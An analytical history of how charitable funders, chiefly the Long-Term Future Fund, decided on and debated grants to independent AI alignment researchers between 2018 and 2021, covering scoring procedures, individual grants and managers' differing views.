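# How funders' views of independent AI alignment researchers changed, 2019 to 2025

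## Who funds independent alignment researchers and how grants are decided

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Some researchers run experiments, training a language model or looking inside one to find out why it behaves as it does. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy. Most alignment researchers have an employer, usually an AI company, a university or a nonprofit. Independent researchers live on grants instead and work without a supervisor, though their funders usually want a progress report.

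Most of the money for these grants comes from a few charitable funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Between 2019 and 2025, both their stated views of independent work and the amount they had to spend changed. These changes are easy to confuse, because a fund may start turning individuals away after losing either confidence in them or a donor.

### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) matters most here because it specialized in small grants and gave many of them to individuals. It began in 2017 and was part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A handful of mostly part-time fund managers chose the grants. The LTFF closed in 2026, and EA Funds reported that year that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total.

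Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period, and it mostly funded organizations. Its AI safety grants tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, according to *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, a December 2024 fundraising essay from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Open Philanthropy also supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money up to 2023, so it indirectly funded some of the LTFF's grants to individuals, though the LTFF chose the recipients.

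The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm called the S-Process. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, evaluators rank projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and in what proportion, and funders who want the same project split the cost. Lightspeed Grants, which started in 2023, used the same algorithm. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightspeed Grants, was also an LTFF manager.

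The FTX Future Fund opened in 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and ended when the exchange collapsed that November. Both its own staff and regrantors (outsiders with a budget to give away) made grants. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) describes the fund as having been an attempt to move a lot of money quickly. Manifund is a website where applicants post their projects in public and donors choose which to fund. No donor is obliged to look at a given project, and applicants have nowhere to explain anything confidential.

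LTFF managers supplied most of these descriptions of other funders, often while asking donors to give to the LTFF instead. Their facts about grant sizes and procedures are probably sound, but their comparisons of quality deserve more caution.

### Four uses of a grant to an individual

A stipend for one person can buy quite different things, and funders often hold different opinions of each.

An upskilling grant pays for study, with little research expected by the end. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) describes invented but representative grants to show donors what their money might fund. One is a four-month stipend of $7,500 to help a physics doctoral student move into AI safety. In a public question session in December 2020, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) reasoned that if someone who tries the field turns out to be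 good at it, a small grant has in a sense paid for a lifetime of research. The manager therefore set a lower bar for testing a newcomer's fit than for research proposals from people the fund already knew.

A grant can pay for a single project. Another hypothetical grant gives $120,000 to a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A manager has to judge whether the results would be valuable and whether this applicant is likely to produce them.

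A bridge grant supports someone until an organization can hire them. The rationale is that organizations pass over candidates who might be excellent but might not, because firing people is bad for morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A grant lets such a candidate do independent work that they can show to employers. Adam Gleave, then a Long-Term Future Fund manager, added in the fund's session that competition had become so severe that extremely talented people were failing to get places on AI doctoral programmes that would have taken them a few years earlier.

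The last use of these grants is to support independent work as a lasting career, with one grant following another and no job in prospect. In late 2020 the LTFF renewed its support for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, and for Joe Collman, both of whom it had first funded in 2019. But renewals tended to face a higher bar. The fund practised hits-based giving, which means backing projects that will probably fail because a few large successes are expected to make up for the failures. That policy gives no reason to renew a grant for a project that is clearly not working. Working alone for years also raises a specific worry. Daniel Eth, another LTFF manager, thought the biggest pitfall was research that drifts away from the real concerns of its field until it is worth very little, according to a write-up reproduced in a comment on the EA Forum's *Independent research* page.

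Gleave was pretty happy with bridge grants, but in the same reply he said he would hesitate to see a large fraction of people working independently for the long term. Without this distinction, he could be quoted selectively as either an enthusiast for funding individuals or a sceptic.

The categories overlap. One invented grant, for example, pays a cybersecurity graduate $50 an hour both to learn about AI safety and to do original research. A grant meant to support a researcher until they find a job can also turn into a career of grant-funded work, without anyone deciding that it should, if they never find one.

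### How an application became a grant

The LTFF's procedure is the best documented. An application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost. The investigator could read the applicant's earlier work, interview the applicant or call a referee, and then gave the application a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it, and the fund approved the application if the average passed the funding bar. The bar was between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of the fund's history and was 2.9 in August 2023.

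Lawyers and administrators then reviewed the applications. *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scoring at a sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, followed by checks on matters such as charity law. Almost every approved application passes these checks.

A score of zero meant that a grant would do as much good as burning the money. A negative score meant that the project would do harm, even ignoring its cost. Managers differed in how they scored projects that seemed slightly harmful when they weren't confident in that judgment. One said that such a project would usually get a positive score well below the bar, so that a colleague who favoured it more strongly could prevail. Another gave a negative score and offered to withdraw it if others felt strongly.

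Averaging reflects how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. The scores below are invented, and the bar is 2.5.

| Situation | Scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enthusiast, four lukewarm colleagues | 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.6 | Funded |
| Three managers mildly in favour, two not | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.4 | Rejected |
| One enthusiast, three lukewarm, one opposed | 5, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 2.0 | Rejected |
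| One enthusiast, one doubtful colleague | 5, 1 | 3.0 | Funded |

The application in the top row of the table was funded even though four of the five managers scored it below the bar. The one in the next row was rejected, although three of the five scored it above the bar. A single firm objection is enough to block an application that another manager is enthusiastic about. One person answering on the fund's behalf in 2020 thought this arrangement was close to ideal, because it let an excited minority make a grant that a majority vote would have blocked.

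The enthusiast's influence also depends on how many people vote. Suppose one manager gives a 5 and everyone else gives the same score, *c*. With five voters, the average is (5 + 4*c*)/5, which exceeds 2.5 only if *c* is above 1.875. With two voters, the average is (5 + *c*)/2, which exceeds 2.5 whenever *c* is above zero.

That makes it important how many managers vote on each application, and their accounts differed somewhat. In September 2023, Linchuan Zhang, who signs as Linch, estimated about two or three. Eth thought the number was higher for large grants and for those near the funding bar. Habryka said that one manager evaluated the vast majority of applications, after which the chair did a quick check. These answers may be compatible if the chair's check counts as a vote. Either way, by 2023 a typical grant to an individual reflected the opinion of one or two people more than that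 of a committee. Earlier rounds had involved more discussion. For its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus.

Growth in applications and grants explains much of the change. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant fell only slightly, from roughly $38,000 to $35,000, so the fund was making many more decisions about small grants. Habryka estimated that it did this with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff.

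The share of applications that succeeded also rose, from about 16% to 30%. These totals include organizations and fields other than AI. Better applicants, more money or lower standards could each produce the same rise, so it is not clear evidence that funders became more enthusiastic about individuals.

### What counts as evidence of a funder's opinion

The most direct evidence of funders' views is the reasons they gave in writing. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published payout reports that list grants and give a manager's reasons for some of them. These reports are unusually frank for a charitable funder, but they mostly explain approvals. Managers were reluctant to criticize applicants by name, and one of them, Caleb Parikh, worried in 2023 that doing so would look like "punching down". By then the fund had stopped requiring detailed reports because its managers were overwhelmed with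 applications. In November 2024 it partly filled the gap by publishing disguised examples of applications that had narrowly succeeded or failed, including one for a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. Many of the fund's longer explanations were also appeals for donations, and most managers said they spoke only for themselves.

Scores are less objective than they look. Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would clear the funding bar, so they chose the exact score less carefully when the answer was obvious. Scores are also not directly comparable from year to year. A higher bar makes it harder for independent researchers to get funding, but it applies to all applicants and does not by itself show whether managers think less of independent work.

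Eligibility terms can also give a misleading impression of what a funder thinks of individual researchers. After EA Funds paused grantmaking in 2025, its *Evaluation Process Update* announced that the LTFF would prioritize registered charities, and that individuals could still apply but should expect to wait longer. The stated reasons were operational, and they are credible because grants to individuals are legally more awkward for a charity than grants to other charities. Similarly, a funder that seldom makes small grants will fund few individuals, whatever it thinks of them.

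Grants show what a funder was willing to fund, which is useful evidence when its managers disagree in public. But the published record is incomplete. EA Funds allowed anonymous grants with no public report, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* payout report mentions two grants, worth $120,000 together, that the managers passed to private funders. Grants also depend on who applies. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned that when nobody else has funded a fairly well-known project, there is sometimes a reason. Adverse selection means that a funder's applicants tend to be people whom other funders have already turned down. A portfolio full of individuals may therefore reflect the rest of the market as much as the funder's taste.

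All but one of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) grants in November 2020 went to individuals. Asked why, Habryka said he thought much of the work suited individuals or very small teams. He also pointed to a gap left by other funders, and said that without Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, much more of the LTFF's money would have gone to established organizations. That September, the fund had described small grants to researchers as its comparative advantage (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Three years later, someone asked whether a small group would stand a better chance of funding than equally impressive people applying separately. The fund manager who replied thought that being an independent researcher "kinda sucks in a variety of ways", but doubted that groups had a better chance and guessed that the fund's actual choices leaned slightly towards individuals.

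## 2018 to 2019: the Long-Term Future Fund turns to individuals

Until late 2018 the LTFF had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) records that he divided his last round of grants, $917,002, among four established organizations. More than half, $488,994, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI alignment. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, received $174,021. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which then ran EA Funds, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, shared the rest.

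Beckstead suggested that the four grantees use the money to save their employees' time, for instance by helping to pay for childcare or better computers. He reasoned that a lack of money was holding back their work much less than it used to. He set the amounts roughly by the number of staff. Both the purpose and the formula ruled out researchers working alone, but he didn't discuss such researchers, so the round is poor evidence of what he thought of them.

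Some observers were more bothered by how rarely the funds made grants. *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), a complaint from that July, describes how its author asked for news in April and learned that neither of Beckstead's two funds had made a grant since January. By September, when MIRI (2018) announced its share of the grant money, Beckstead was leaving the funds.

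Five people replaced him: Oliver Habryka, Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Matt Fallshaw. Their first round was small and hurried, and none of it paid an individual to do alignment research. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists $50,000 for MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put alignment ideas into practice, and $45,500 for a summer school, a forecasting community and an informal conference.

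The open call had nevertheless attracted more than 50 applications from small projects, and the managers would have liked to fund about $250,000 worth of them. They guessed that they could find $800,000 worth of such projects a year. They assumed that established organizations should still get most of the money, 60%, and small projects 40%, so they calculated that the fund could comfortably spend $2 million a year.

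### The April 2019 round

EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150 in the next round. CFAR, MIRI and Ought received $250,000, or 29%, and the other $625,150 went to 18 named people. Some of the grants to individuals paid for something other than the recipient's own research.

| Use of the money | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations: CFAR ($150,000), MIRI ($50,000) and Ought ($50,000) | 3 | $250,000 |
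| Technical alignment research: Alex Turner, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo ($30,000 each) | 4 | $120,000 |
| AI strategy research by Tegan McCaslin ($30,000) and study by Orpheus Lummis ($10,000) | 2 | $40,000 |
| Other research: Lucius Caviola ($50,000) and Connor Flexman ($20,000) | 2 | $70,000 |
| Events, forecasting platforms, videos, community projects and hired help | 10 | $395,150 |

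The four technical alignment grants made up 14% of the round. Excluding Turner, who was a doctoral student, alignment researchers without institutional backing received only $90,000, about a tenth of the round. The fund's apparent turn to individual researchers was mostly a turn to small projects with a single named applicant.

The fund's turn to individuals had a lot to do with money. After applications closed, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, equal to four-fifths of what the round paid out, and the managers reopened applications for two more weeks. The organizations' own finances mattered too. Habryka thought very highly of MIRI but recommended only $50,000 because it already had solid funding. He wasn't comfortable with this reasoning, and argued that if a few projects do most of the good, the best team may deserve far more money even after meeting its obvious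 needs. He ended up confused about how much MIRI should get, and said he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to grant.

CFAR received the largest grant of the round despite many doubts about it. Its founding staff had left, and Habryka wasn't sure its workshops would stay as good. But it had skipped its usual fundraiser, and he feared that without a grant it would have to lay off many of its staff. In both decisions he considered who needed the money, and neither suggests that he preferred individuals to organizations as such.

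The managers had recommended 23 grants, worth $923,150. CEA, which had the final say, turned down a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor, because the request didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. A private donor later supported her. Another donor paid $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction about scientific thinking.

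### Alex Turner and the case for initiative

Turner was in the third year of a computer science doctorate and supported himself by teaching. He asked for one or more terms' income so that he could spend more time on alignment. He studied impact measures, which measure how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that its designers can penalize it for changing too much. With a good measure, a system whose goal is to make paperclips would stop at a few thousand instead of using up everything within reach. Turner's proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalizes actions that greatly alter the system's ability to achieve other goals.

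Habryka was excited about how Turner had got this far. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, the discussion forum Habryka ran. Turner had started on open problems long before finishing the reading people usually recommend, published his ideas early and asked for criticism. He had quickly made new contributions and recently collaborated with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Habryka wanted many other people to follow this example and hoped the fund would pay more of them.

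He had a much lower opinion of the research itself. He thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on what he saw as the core problems, and he knew other researchers who agreed. He also worried that a grant might draw attention away from better approaches. So he asked alignment researchers whose judgment he trusted, found several who liked the work, and mostly deferred to them. He said he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none without their endorsement.

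This write-up is the closest the round came to a general argument for funding individuals, but Habryka was praising Turner's initiative, which a researcher can also show while working for an employer. Turner belonged to a university, and the grant bought him out of teaching. Someone could share all of Habryka's admiration for Turner and still think that such a person would do better work inside a research group.

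### Alex Zhu's three "deconfusion" researchers

The three grants Zhu wrote up are closer to independent research in the strict sense. He described all three recipients as doing deconfusion research, which tries to make a vague idea clear enough to reason about. This work comes before building or testing anything, so a researcher may have little to show for a long time.

Kunapuli wanted to understand two ideas from AI safety by studying living systems. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without doing serious damage. Robustness to distributional shift means continuing to behave well when conditions differ from those in training. He pointed out in his application that most mutations neither kill the organism nor cause its ecosystem to collapse, which is surprising in something so complicated. If biologists can explain how organisms try out new forms so safely, the explanation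 might also apply to AI. Kunapuli had spent a summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute and six months helping to run an AI hardware start-up.

Srinivasan wanted to prove what an AI system can and cannot think about from its architecture and training. Zhu's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It can represent board patterns and sequences of moves, which aren't rich enough to express a plan for taking over the world. Developers already make such judgments by intuition. Zhu feared they would get them wrong with more powerful systems, especially when competition gave them a reason to believe their own system was safe.

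Girardo was looking for the basic elements a mind could use to build abstractions on top of other abstractions. He drew on several branches of mathematics and on theoretical neuroscience. His plan is the hardest of the three for an outsider to picture, and Zhu explained it in a single sentence.

Zhu gave nearly the same reasons each time. He found the research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI, had also recommended Girardo to him. Zhu disclosed in Srinivasan's write-up that the two were former business partners who had founded a software company together. He didn't cite any finished alignment research by the applicant in any of the three write-ups.

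Conversation is some evidence of how a person thinks, and with work at this stage there may be no other evidence. But what it shows depends heavily on the listener, and a manager can learn a great deal from someone whose research never leads anywhere. Zhu arranged for researchers at MIRI to assess the quality of all three projects. This guarded against his being too generous to people he knew, but less against the whole approach being mistaken, because MIRI was itself betting on fundamental theory. He gave no date for the assessments and no standard that the work had to meet.

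### Time to look for a job, and time to study

McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies the future course of AI. She proposed to investigate questions in AI forecasting and strategy while looking for a research position with or under more senior people. This makes hers a bridge grant, although it is listed as "independent research".

Habryka recommended the grant more because of her position than her project. She had already spent several years among people working on existential risk, and an equally able newcomer would need years to earn the same trust, so he thought it was cheap to help her find the right place. Salaries in the field had been low for a long time, so people who left a job there often had few savings and had to do whatever brought in money soonest, instead of learning from what had gone wrong or trying out other organizations. He had read a little of her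 work and found it promising, but said this wasn't why he recommended the grant. If she came back in six months for more solo research funding, he would want to read much more of her work.

Habryka felt less sure of the grant to Lummis than of any other he recommended in the round. Lummis planned to study before starting a doctorate in machine learning, and the plan included textbooks, writing well-known learning algorithms from scratch, and a public index of AI safety papers. Habryka thought that students on the usual academic path could easily end up making AI more capable, which he considered harmful on the whole, and that time to reflect might prevent this. He didn't know Lummis well and hadn't followed up the favourable reviews he had heard. He would have arranged a conversation if he'd had slightly more time. He recommended the grant anyway, partly because, at $10,000, it was the smallest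 of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

That last reason depends on the size of the grant. A fund can afford to misjudge some grants of $10,000 or $30,000, and accepting those mistakes saves hours of checking. The argument weakens as one person's grants accumulate, because several renewals can add up to as much as a single grant that would have received close scrutiny.

### What readers objected to

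The announcement drew more than 200 comments on the EA Forum. Many praised its frankness, and some readers worried that harsh questioning would discourage managers from explaining themselves again. The objection most relevant to independent researchers was about personal connections.

Habryka had admitted that he turned down some good plans because he had no quick way to assess the applicant, and that this probably favoured people the managers had dealt with before. Readers found this understandable but unfortunate. One thought that a fund manager without time to vet strangers shouldn't have the job, and suggested judging proposals without names if time was that short. Habryka answered that he had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 recipients he wrote up. He said that second-hand connections and good judgment in public online discussions mattered more. EA Funds had also picked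 the managers to minimise overlap between their networks.

He thought blind review would make matters worse. Properly checking a stranger through interviews and references took at least five hours and often ten, and he expected that without such checks the average grant would do more harm than good. The round had attracted almost 100 applications, and he estimated that these checks would have added 250 to 500 hours to the roughly 80 that the unpaid managers had already spent. Weeding out the weaker half first might have halved the extra work. He still believed the LTFF examined its grants more thoroughly per dollar than almost any other funder in the field.

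These replies explain the reliance on references but don't solve the problem. An excellent applicant with no contacts in the field could still lose to a weaker one with a trusted person to vouch for them. Independent researchers are especially exposed to this because they have no employer whose reputation can replace an introduction.

Small grants were also expensive to handle. Habryka defended the fund's $10,000 minimum by estimating that each grant cost roughly $2,000 to administer, which would be a fifth of the grant to Lummis. A commenter replied that managers could count the $2,000 as part of the grant's cost, because a very good $5,000 grant would still be worth making.

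Another complaint was about standards of evidence, and it focused on the grant for the Harry Potter books. One commenter argued that effective altruism promises careful analysis and that this grant had none. Habryka replied that managers should fund whatever they think will do the most good, even when their evidence is hard to pass on to others, then explain as much as they can and look for reasons to change their minds. His reply could also apply to Zhu's grants, which rested on impressions that readers couldn't check.

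Yet those grants drew little criticism. One reader counted four recommendations, worth $138,000 in total, to which several commenters had unresolved objections: the books, the forecasting site Metaculus, and the two $20,000 grants to Lee and Flexman. Flexman was to study how experts in different fields pass on their skills. Habryka, his main advocate, lived in the same group house and conceded that he had seen no externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's competence. One sceptical commenter listed Kunapuli but gave no argument. Perhaps readers said little about the research grants because research was harder for them to judge than fan fiction.

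Another commenter thought it made sense to take a chance on promising people trying something new, such as Zhu, but that someone who had already worked in the field for two years, such as Lee, should be able to show more concrete results. By this standard, the longer researchers have been funded, the stronger their evidence should be.

To apply such a rule, a fund has to find out what its earlier grants produced. When a reader asked about this, Habryka said the managers didn't have time for regular follow-ups. They would look closely at grantees' past work when they reapplied, as he expected many to do. He thought he would probably evaluate them better when a new decision depended on it. But the fund would learn little about people who didn't reapply, whether they had given up or found a good job. A public evaluation of the 2018 and 2019 grants didn't come out until June 2021.

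Habryka was still optimistic about the supply of good applicants. He expected about $1.6 million a year in donations, and was 75% confident that the fund could use another $1 million well. He thought the extra grants would be at most about 20% less valuable than the weakest ones the fund was already making. This was a strong claim, given that he had just explained that he lacked the time to assess many of the applicants.

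### A cheaper way to support people without jobs

Some readers suggested that the EA Hotel could provide the same breathing space for less. The hotel, in Blackpool, England, let people working on effective altruist projects live there free for up to two years. Hosting one person cost about $7,500 a year, so the $30,000 that McCaslin received would have covered four years of stays.

The hotel had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Habryka posted his assessment under the fund's announcement. He liked the idea of a safety net, because he thought people who fear running out of money avoid risky projects, and that such projects produced much of the community's value. He favoured paying the hotel's costs for a year. He also thought it was more likely to do harm than most projects he had recommended, though probably not much harm. He expected it to attract young, dedicated people looking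 for guidance, who would be easy targets for anyone seeking influence. He expected others to be there because nobody had offered them a job or a grant, and thought they might come to resent the rest of the community.

The hotel's founder replied that guests were about 28 on average and kept in touch with the wider movement. A former guest added that most had been involved in the movement for some time and already had settled views. The exchange is an early sign that Habryka, who was enthusiastic about funding individuals, also worried about the people around them. A stipend pays for a researcher's time but doesn't provide colleagues, and he did not assume that every group of colleagues would be good for the researcher.

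### The rounds that followed

The fund kept making small grants after the large donation was spent. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists 13 grants worth $415,697, an average of about $32,000, compared with about $35,000 for each of the 18 people named in April. The manager most excited about a grant still usually wrote the explanation, so the published reasons tended to reflect the most enthusiastic view within the fund.

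Habryka explained that the managers had changed their voting method partway through the April round because the original favoured grants that everyone found vaguely good but nobody loved. Under the new method, each manager could propose how to use 15% of the budget, mostly at their own discretion unless a colleague vetoed the choice. The managers also pooled their suggestions for more of the money. The change added one grant and dropped one, so it can't explain why so much of the money went to individuals in April.

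Regular open calls probably mattered more. Under Beckstead, people without an organization had no obvious time to ask for funding. After April 2019, the fund invited applications with deadlines in June and October 2019 and in January and June 2020.

McCaslin returned in the November 2019 round and received $40,000, largely to continue the same research. Vojtěch Kovařík received $43,000 for research of his own. McCaslin had by then worked with other researchers whom the manager trusted, and they gave her good testimonials. She had also sent in drafts, including one that compared evolution with the way deep learning systems improve, and the manager thought them promising enough to fund. None of this was published work yet, but it was much more than the fund had asked for in April. Her first grant, which was meant to support her between jobs, had led to a second one for independent research.

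The Long-Term Future Fund had more trouble keeping up its public explanations than its grants. It did not publish its report on the April 2020 round until September 18.

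## 2020 to 2021: fund managers disagree about long-term independent work

By the end of 2020, Alex Zhu had left the LTFF, and Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal had joined it. When the managers took questions from the public that December, someone asked what happened to independent researchers once their first grant ran out. The fund seemed to renew few of these grants, and the questioner worried that people would go back to safer jobs in universities and established organizations. Three of the five managers explained their views on independent work, and they disagreed too much for their answers to be treated as a single opinion held by the fund.

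### Gleave, Bergal and Habryka

Gleave was the most doubtful. In the Long-Term Future Fund's session, he said he tended to think it was hard for people to do great work independently. He was still open to funding it, but wanted a compelling case that no organization would suit the applicant. He saw huge advantages in the structure and mentorship that organizations provide. If organizations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster.

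Gleave called part of this a hunch. He suspected most independent researchers were less productive than they would be at an organization, though many couldn't join one because of where they lived or because no organization had room for them. He was comparing how productive the same person would be in each setting, so a list of good independent research wouldn't refute him. He thought case studies of major breakthroughs or research on the incentives in academic funding might help, but he didn't expect a definitive answer.

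Gleave said some of his colleagues believed the opposite because they thought academic and industry labs gave researchers bad incentives. He partly agreed, writing in 2021 that universities and corporate labs both undervalue distillation, which means explaining and organizing other people's ideas. Daniel Eth, a guest manager that spring, thought many academics would dismiss some useful work on AI forecasting as too speculative. An employer can therefore improve a researcher's work through mentorship but also push the researcher towards less useful questions. The managers weighed these two effects differently, and none had measured either.

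Gleave said he would be more enthusiastic about independent work if there were flourishing communities of independent researchers. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical discussion, already helped. But independent work still seemed to him much worse than a job at an organization, especially for anyone who might later want a conventional career.

Bergal explained this position in an exchange with Linda Linsefors, who was trying to build a looser network for researchers without formal jobs. Linsefors pointed out that AI safety organizations had too few openings for everyone who wanted to help. Even entry-level jobs were very competitive, so a rejection was weak evidence that someone couldn't have done well. Bergal agreed and called this one of the reasons for being "currently excited about funding independent work".

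That reason depends on the job market, so it would weaken if organizations began hiring many more people, even if Bergal thought no less of independent researchers. Bergal also agreed with Gleave that part of the fund's work was to support people while organizations grew. The two could easily have voted for the same grant for different reasons. Bergal might have supported it because a good candidate had nowhere else to work, while Gleave might have expected an organization to have room for that candidate soon.

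Bergal sometimes made little distinction between independent researchers and organizations. In 2021 the fund gave $70,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organization with a very new team working on long-term questions. Bergal assessed the team much as she would have assessed several independent researchers, by looking at what each member had done. Two years later, in *Reflections on My Time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Bergal wrote that the fund had been important as a big funder of individuals, small projects and new organizations. The grants Bergal called "great" included those to Robert Miles for videos, to David Krueger for a university lab, and to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors.

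Habryka made the most positive case. He pointed to the gap left by other funders and compared grants to individuals with academic funding, in which many people explore different directions. He argued that online forums let individuals contribute without a whole organization around them. He ran LessWrong, so he knew well what such a forum could do but also had more reason than most to believe in it.

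His remaining reason was that he thought the managers were better at judging individuals and small projects than organizations. If a new organization grew to a budget of $1 million a year, he didn't feel the fund could assess its work well enough to justify paying even half of that. Three organizations at $500,000 each would also have used up almost all of the fund's annual budget. Ozzie Gooen, another guest manager in 2021, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May report that a typical $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate, but a $4 million project could easily take more than 60, even if the applicants wanted only $20,000 from the fund. For a small fund with part-time managers, this favours individuals whether or not they do better research.

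Someone also asked the managers how they would spend a billion dollars, and their answers show what they would fund if money weren't short. Habryka guessed that he would pick the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future and give each at least $10 million to build what he called an "exoskeleton" around themselves. He would also expand LessWrong and the EA Forum and pay researchers who worked mainly there, using peer evaluation to keep them accountable. Another manager started with organizations and would give those with trustworthy leaders as much money as they could plausibly use in ten years. Habryka was open to researchers having staff and support, but he wanted to start with the researcher and let the organization form around them.

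### The bridge argument and its forecast

Gleave supported grants to individuals because he thought AI safety organizations couldn't hire all the good candidates. He estimated that most of these organizations could grow by only 10–30% a year while giving new staff adequate mentorship, and interest in the field had grown much faster than that. A larger pool of applicants would let them choose better people, but wouldn't necessarily lead them to hire more.

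He expected the shortage of places to end. If organizations kept up that rate, they would eventually grow faster than the supply of talent, and his median guess was that this would take three to seven years. Until then, grants could give talented people time to develop and perhaps to found organizations. After that, the share of the fund's grants going to individuals should fall. He stressed that this was a personal view and that others at the fund were more excited about independent research over the long term.

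A simple example shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose organizations employ 100 researchers, nobody leaves, and 40 new people become good enough to hire each year. If organizations grow by a fraction *g* each year, they add 100 × *g* × (1 + *g*)^(*n* − 1) jobs in year *n*.

| Growth per year | New jobs in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | First year with at least 40 new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
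| 10% | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | Year 16 |
| 20% | 20 | 29 | 41 | 60 | Year 5 |
| 30% | 30 | 51 | 86 | 145 | Year 3 |

On these invented numbers, the middle and top of Gleave's range fit his forecast, but the bottom misses it by about a decade. Even at 20% growth, people from earlier years would still be waiting for jobs when the number of jobs caught up with the number of newcomers. About 53 people would be without a job at the end of year 4, and organizations wouldn't absorb them all until year 8. A fund that followed this argument would have to keep paying for a while after the shortage had begun to ease.

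The supply of talent matters just as much, and Gleave gave no figure for its growth. If the 40 newcomers increased by 10% a year while organizations grew by 20%, new jobs wouldn't catch up until year 9, and if both grew by 20%, they never would. Bridge grants would then become permanent support for the field, which is close to what Gleave wanted to avoid.

Gooen objected that some organizations could grow much faster. He thought scarce funding encouraged founders to design organizations that worked well when small, because a founder who planned for a large one had to trust that the only big funder would pay for it later. He suggested more engineering and data work, which might use tens of millions of dollars a year. Gleave agreed that more large funders would help, but thought new research fields were especially hard to expand. A technology company can grow quickly because it hires people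 who already know how to program, whereas the only successful ways he had seen of teaching research involved something like an apprenticeship. He guessed that freeing senior researchers to mentor more people might double the growth rate at most.

He thought the best way to absorb most junior people was for them to do doctorates on any AI topic with a good supervisor, then move to more important work. This would produce researchers in three to five years. Gooen agreed reluctantly, saying that graduate school in some fields could be long and demoralizing and occasionally caused serious psychological problems.

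Linsefors disputed a different part of the argument, the assumption that researchers need an organization to mentor them. She argued that the founders of the existing AI safety organizations hadn't had AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. She described an organization as, in a sense, just a collaboration between formerly independent researchers that had "crystalized". She thought it might look better if most researchers belonged to universities or respected companies, but wanted a minority to be free of the pressures there.

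This objection shows that good work without a mentor is possible. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the founders are the ones who succeeded, and people who tried and failed are much harder to find. Still, rare successes matter a lot to a fund that practises hits-based giving. If one independent researcher in fifty starts an important organization, paying all fifty might be worthwhile even if the other forty-nine would have done better in a job. Both Gleave and Linsefors may have been right, since Gleave was mostly talking about the typical researcher and Linsefors about the exceptional one.

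### Renewals and the pressure to make safer grants

The managers had no general objection to funding someone repeatedly, but they would renew a grant only if the researcher had made strong progress and independent work was still their best option. Most grants to individuals paid for a career change or a single project, so the managers expected most to end without a renewal. Researchers who did reapply faced the fund's higher bar for renewals.

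That left researchers to find their next income themselves. The fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, but had no systematic way to find grantees long-term support. Gavin Taylor, a board member of the virtual research institute IGDORE, suggested that independent researchers could apply to academic funding agencies through such institutes, which administer the money and usually charge less than a university. Steven Byrnes replied that an American researcher whose funder could pay them directly might lose money this way, after taxes and fees. He had calculated this for his own case and warned that the result might differ elsewhere.

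In another exchange, about risk, Linchuan Zhang, who wasn't yet an LTFF manager, said that none of the fund's 2020 grants looked obviously foolish to him and that he disagreed with only one. This worried him because, if an informed outsider could quickly see the merit of nearly every grant, the managers might be passing over good ones that only they knew enough to appreciate. By contrast, he had found many of the April 2019 grants suspicious at the time, but later decided that several of those had been good.

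Habryka agreed, telling people who had questions for the Long-Term Future Fund that pressure towards lower-risk grants had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot" and was one reason he had become less involved. He considered Zhu's departure a great loss in this respect. But he was reasonably optimistic that it would take more risks again, and in a later update he said he was more excited about the fund than he had been in a long time.

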